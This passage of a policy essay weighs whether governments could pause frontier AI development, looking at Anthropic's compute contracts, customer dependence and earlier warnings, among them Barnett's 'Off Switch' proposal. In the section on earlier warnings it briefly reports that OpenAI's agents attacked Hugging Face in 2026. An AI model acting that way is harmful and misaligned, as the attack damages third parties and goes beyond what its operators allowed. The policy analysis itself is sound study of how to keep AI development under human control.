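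These totals are a poor guide to lock-in, even though they make the industry look unstoppable. Money already spent is gone whether or not a company pauses, and spending plans can change. Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion in October because some outside capacity would arrive late. Epoch AI also suggests that the leading developers may use a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years. Their compute could then grow only as fast as total chip production, which might slow them down.

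Future obligations are more revealing. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, almost all of it for computing, with some payments running to 2045. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the first year, leaving $380.9 billion over the next three and a quarter years, or about $117 billion a year. That is 45% more than its current annual revenue of $81 billion, and it excludes staff pay.

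Anthropic therefore needs to grow just to pay for its computing. It might survive a six-month pause, but a halt of several years would probably force it to renegotiate its contracts or rent its capacity to others. The contracts don't strictly require it to race, since it could also grow by selling existing models to more customers. But they make slow growth much more dangerous for the company than it was before it signed them. A government planning a long halt would have to decide who bears the loss. These contracts are the clearest sign in the available figures that an incentive has become harder to change.

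Dependence on AI is growing too. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had brought it at least $10 million. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's users at around a billion. These people and organisations would object to losing the models they have, but a pause in training wouldn't take those models away, so they might accept one calmly. Barnett's plan takes advantage of this, but it would meet far more resistance if a dangerous model had already spread, because governments would then have to monitor use as well.

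### Acting on a threshold nobody can see

Barnett advises governments to act early because clearer signals may come too late. One objection is that someone could make this argument at any date, whether 2016 or 2036, since a threshold that nobody can see might always be just ahead.

Whether that is a flaw depends on what the action costs. Suppose the option of restraint is worth 100. A measure that helps preserve it and costs 1 a year is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of losing the option by more than one percentage point, while a measure that costs 30 a year has to lower it by more than 30 points. So even when the threshold can't be seen, cheap measures can be justified year after year, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire, but expensive ones require some evidence that the danger is near.

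Barnett mostly recommends measures short of a halt that he thinks have few drawbacks: tracking chips, keeping chip production in few places, developing ways to monitor chips, following AI capabilities and talking to China. But some may have more drawbacks than he suggests. Limits on sales to small buyers would burden universities and new companies, and export controls on chipmaking equipment might spoil the talks with China that he also wants.

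His claim that there are no reliable indicators is too strong if he means the available ones are useless. He wants governments to track capabilities so that they know when to act, which would be pointless if capabilities were no guide. An indicator too crude to locate a threshold can still show that the yearly chance of crossing it has risen. The 2026 figures on automated research show such a rise, even at the cautious end of METR's range. They support doing more than in 2023 but don't show how much more.

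The argument that governments should act because nobody knows where the threshold lies also has a practical problem. One cautious government might accept Barnett's reasoning, but a group of rivals, like Barrett and Dannenberg's students, may need a more definite threshold before they all contribute.

### Earlier warnings that time was short

People have said before that the time to act was running out, and enough time has passed to check some of what they said.

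The pause letter of March 2023 asked developers to stop at once, but its signatories never said when it would be too late. Developers then trained several more generations of models without a catastrophe, and in 2026 some of them still managed to pause briefly, so the letter was wrong if it meant that the next generation would be too late.

Anthropic gave a more specific warning in *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024. It urged governments to act within eighteen months because the window for preventing risks in advance was closing fast. When that period ended in April 2026, California had passed SB 53, but Congress had passed nothing comparable. Less than three months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic was roughly right about when serious trouble would start, but governments didn't lose the chance to regulate, and the attack probably made them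 more willing to.

The third warning came from Barnett himself. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), he and Scher called for urgent work on an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt AI development on demand. They described light regulation as untenable and expected governments to become more involved as AI grew in strategic importance. Nineteen months later, governments are more involved, as the European Commission's new powers and Trump's task force show. But American regulation is still light, and nobody has built the switch. In June 2026, Barnett still thought governments had an opportunity to act. He and Scher had set no deadline, so events could not prove them wrong about the timing.

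This record is a good reason to distrust short deadlines, but it is weaker evidence that there is still time to act, because a correct warning may follow many false ones. Also, no government has tried to impose the restraint that Barnett describes, so nobody knows whether it would still work.

Warnings about a particular measure are easier to check. The members of Congress who warned about MIRVs in 1969 could identify the end of testing as the event that mattered and count the remaining test flights. Some of Barnett's pathways allow the same precision. A limit on compute fails when dangerous models need less compute than the limit, and rules for human researchers lose most of their effect when AI does most of the research. In both cases people can decide beforehand what to measure and how they will respond to a given reading. California wrote a threshold of 10^26 operations into law in 2025,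 and within about a year most of one leading company's new models fell below it, which suggests how soon such a reading can come.
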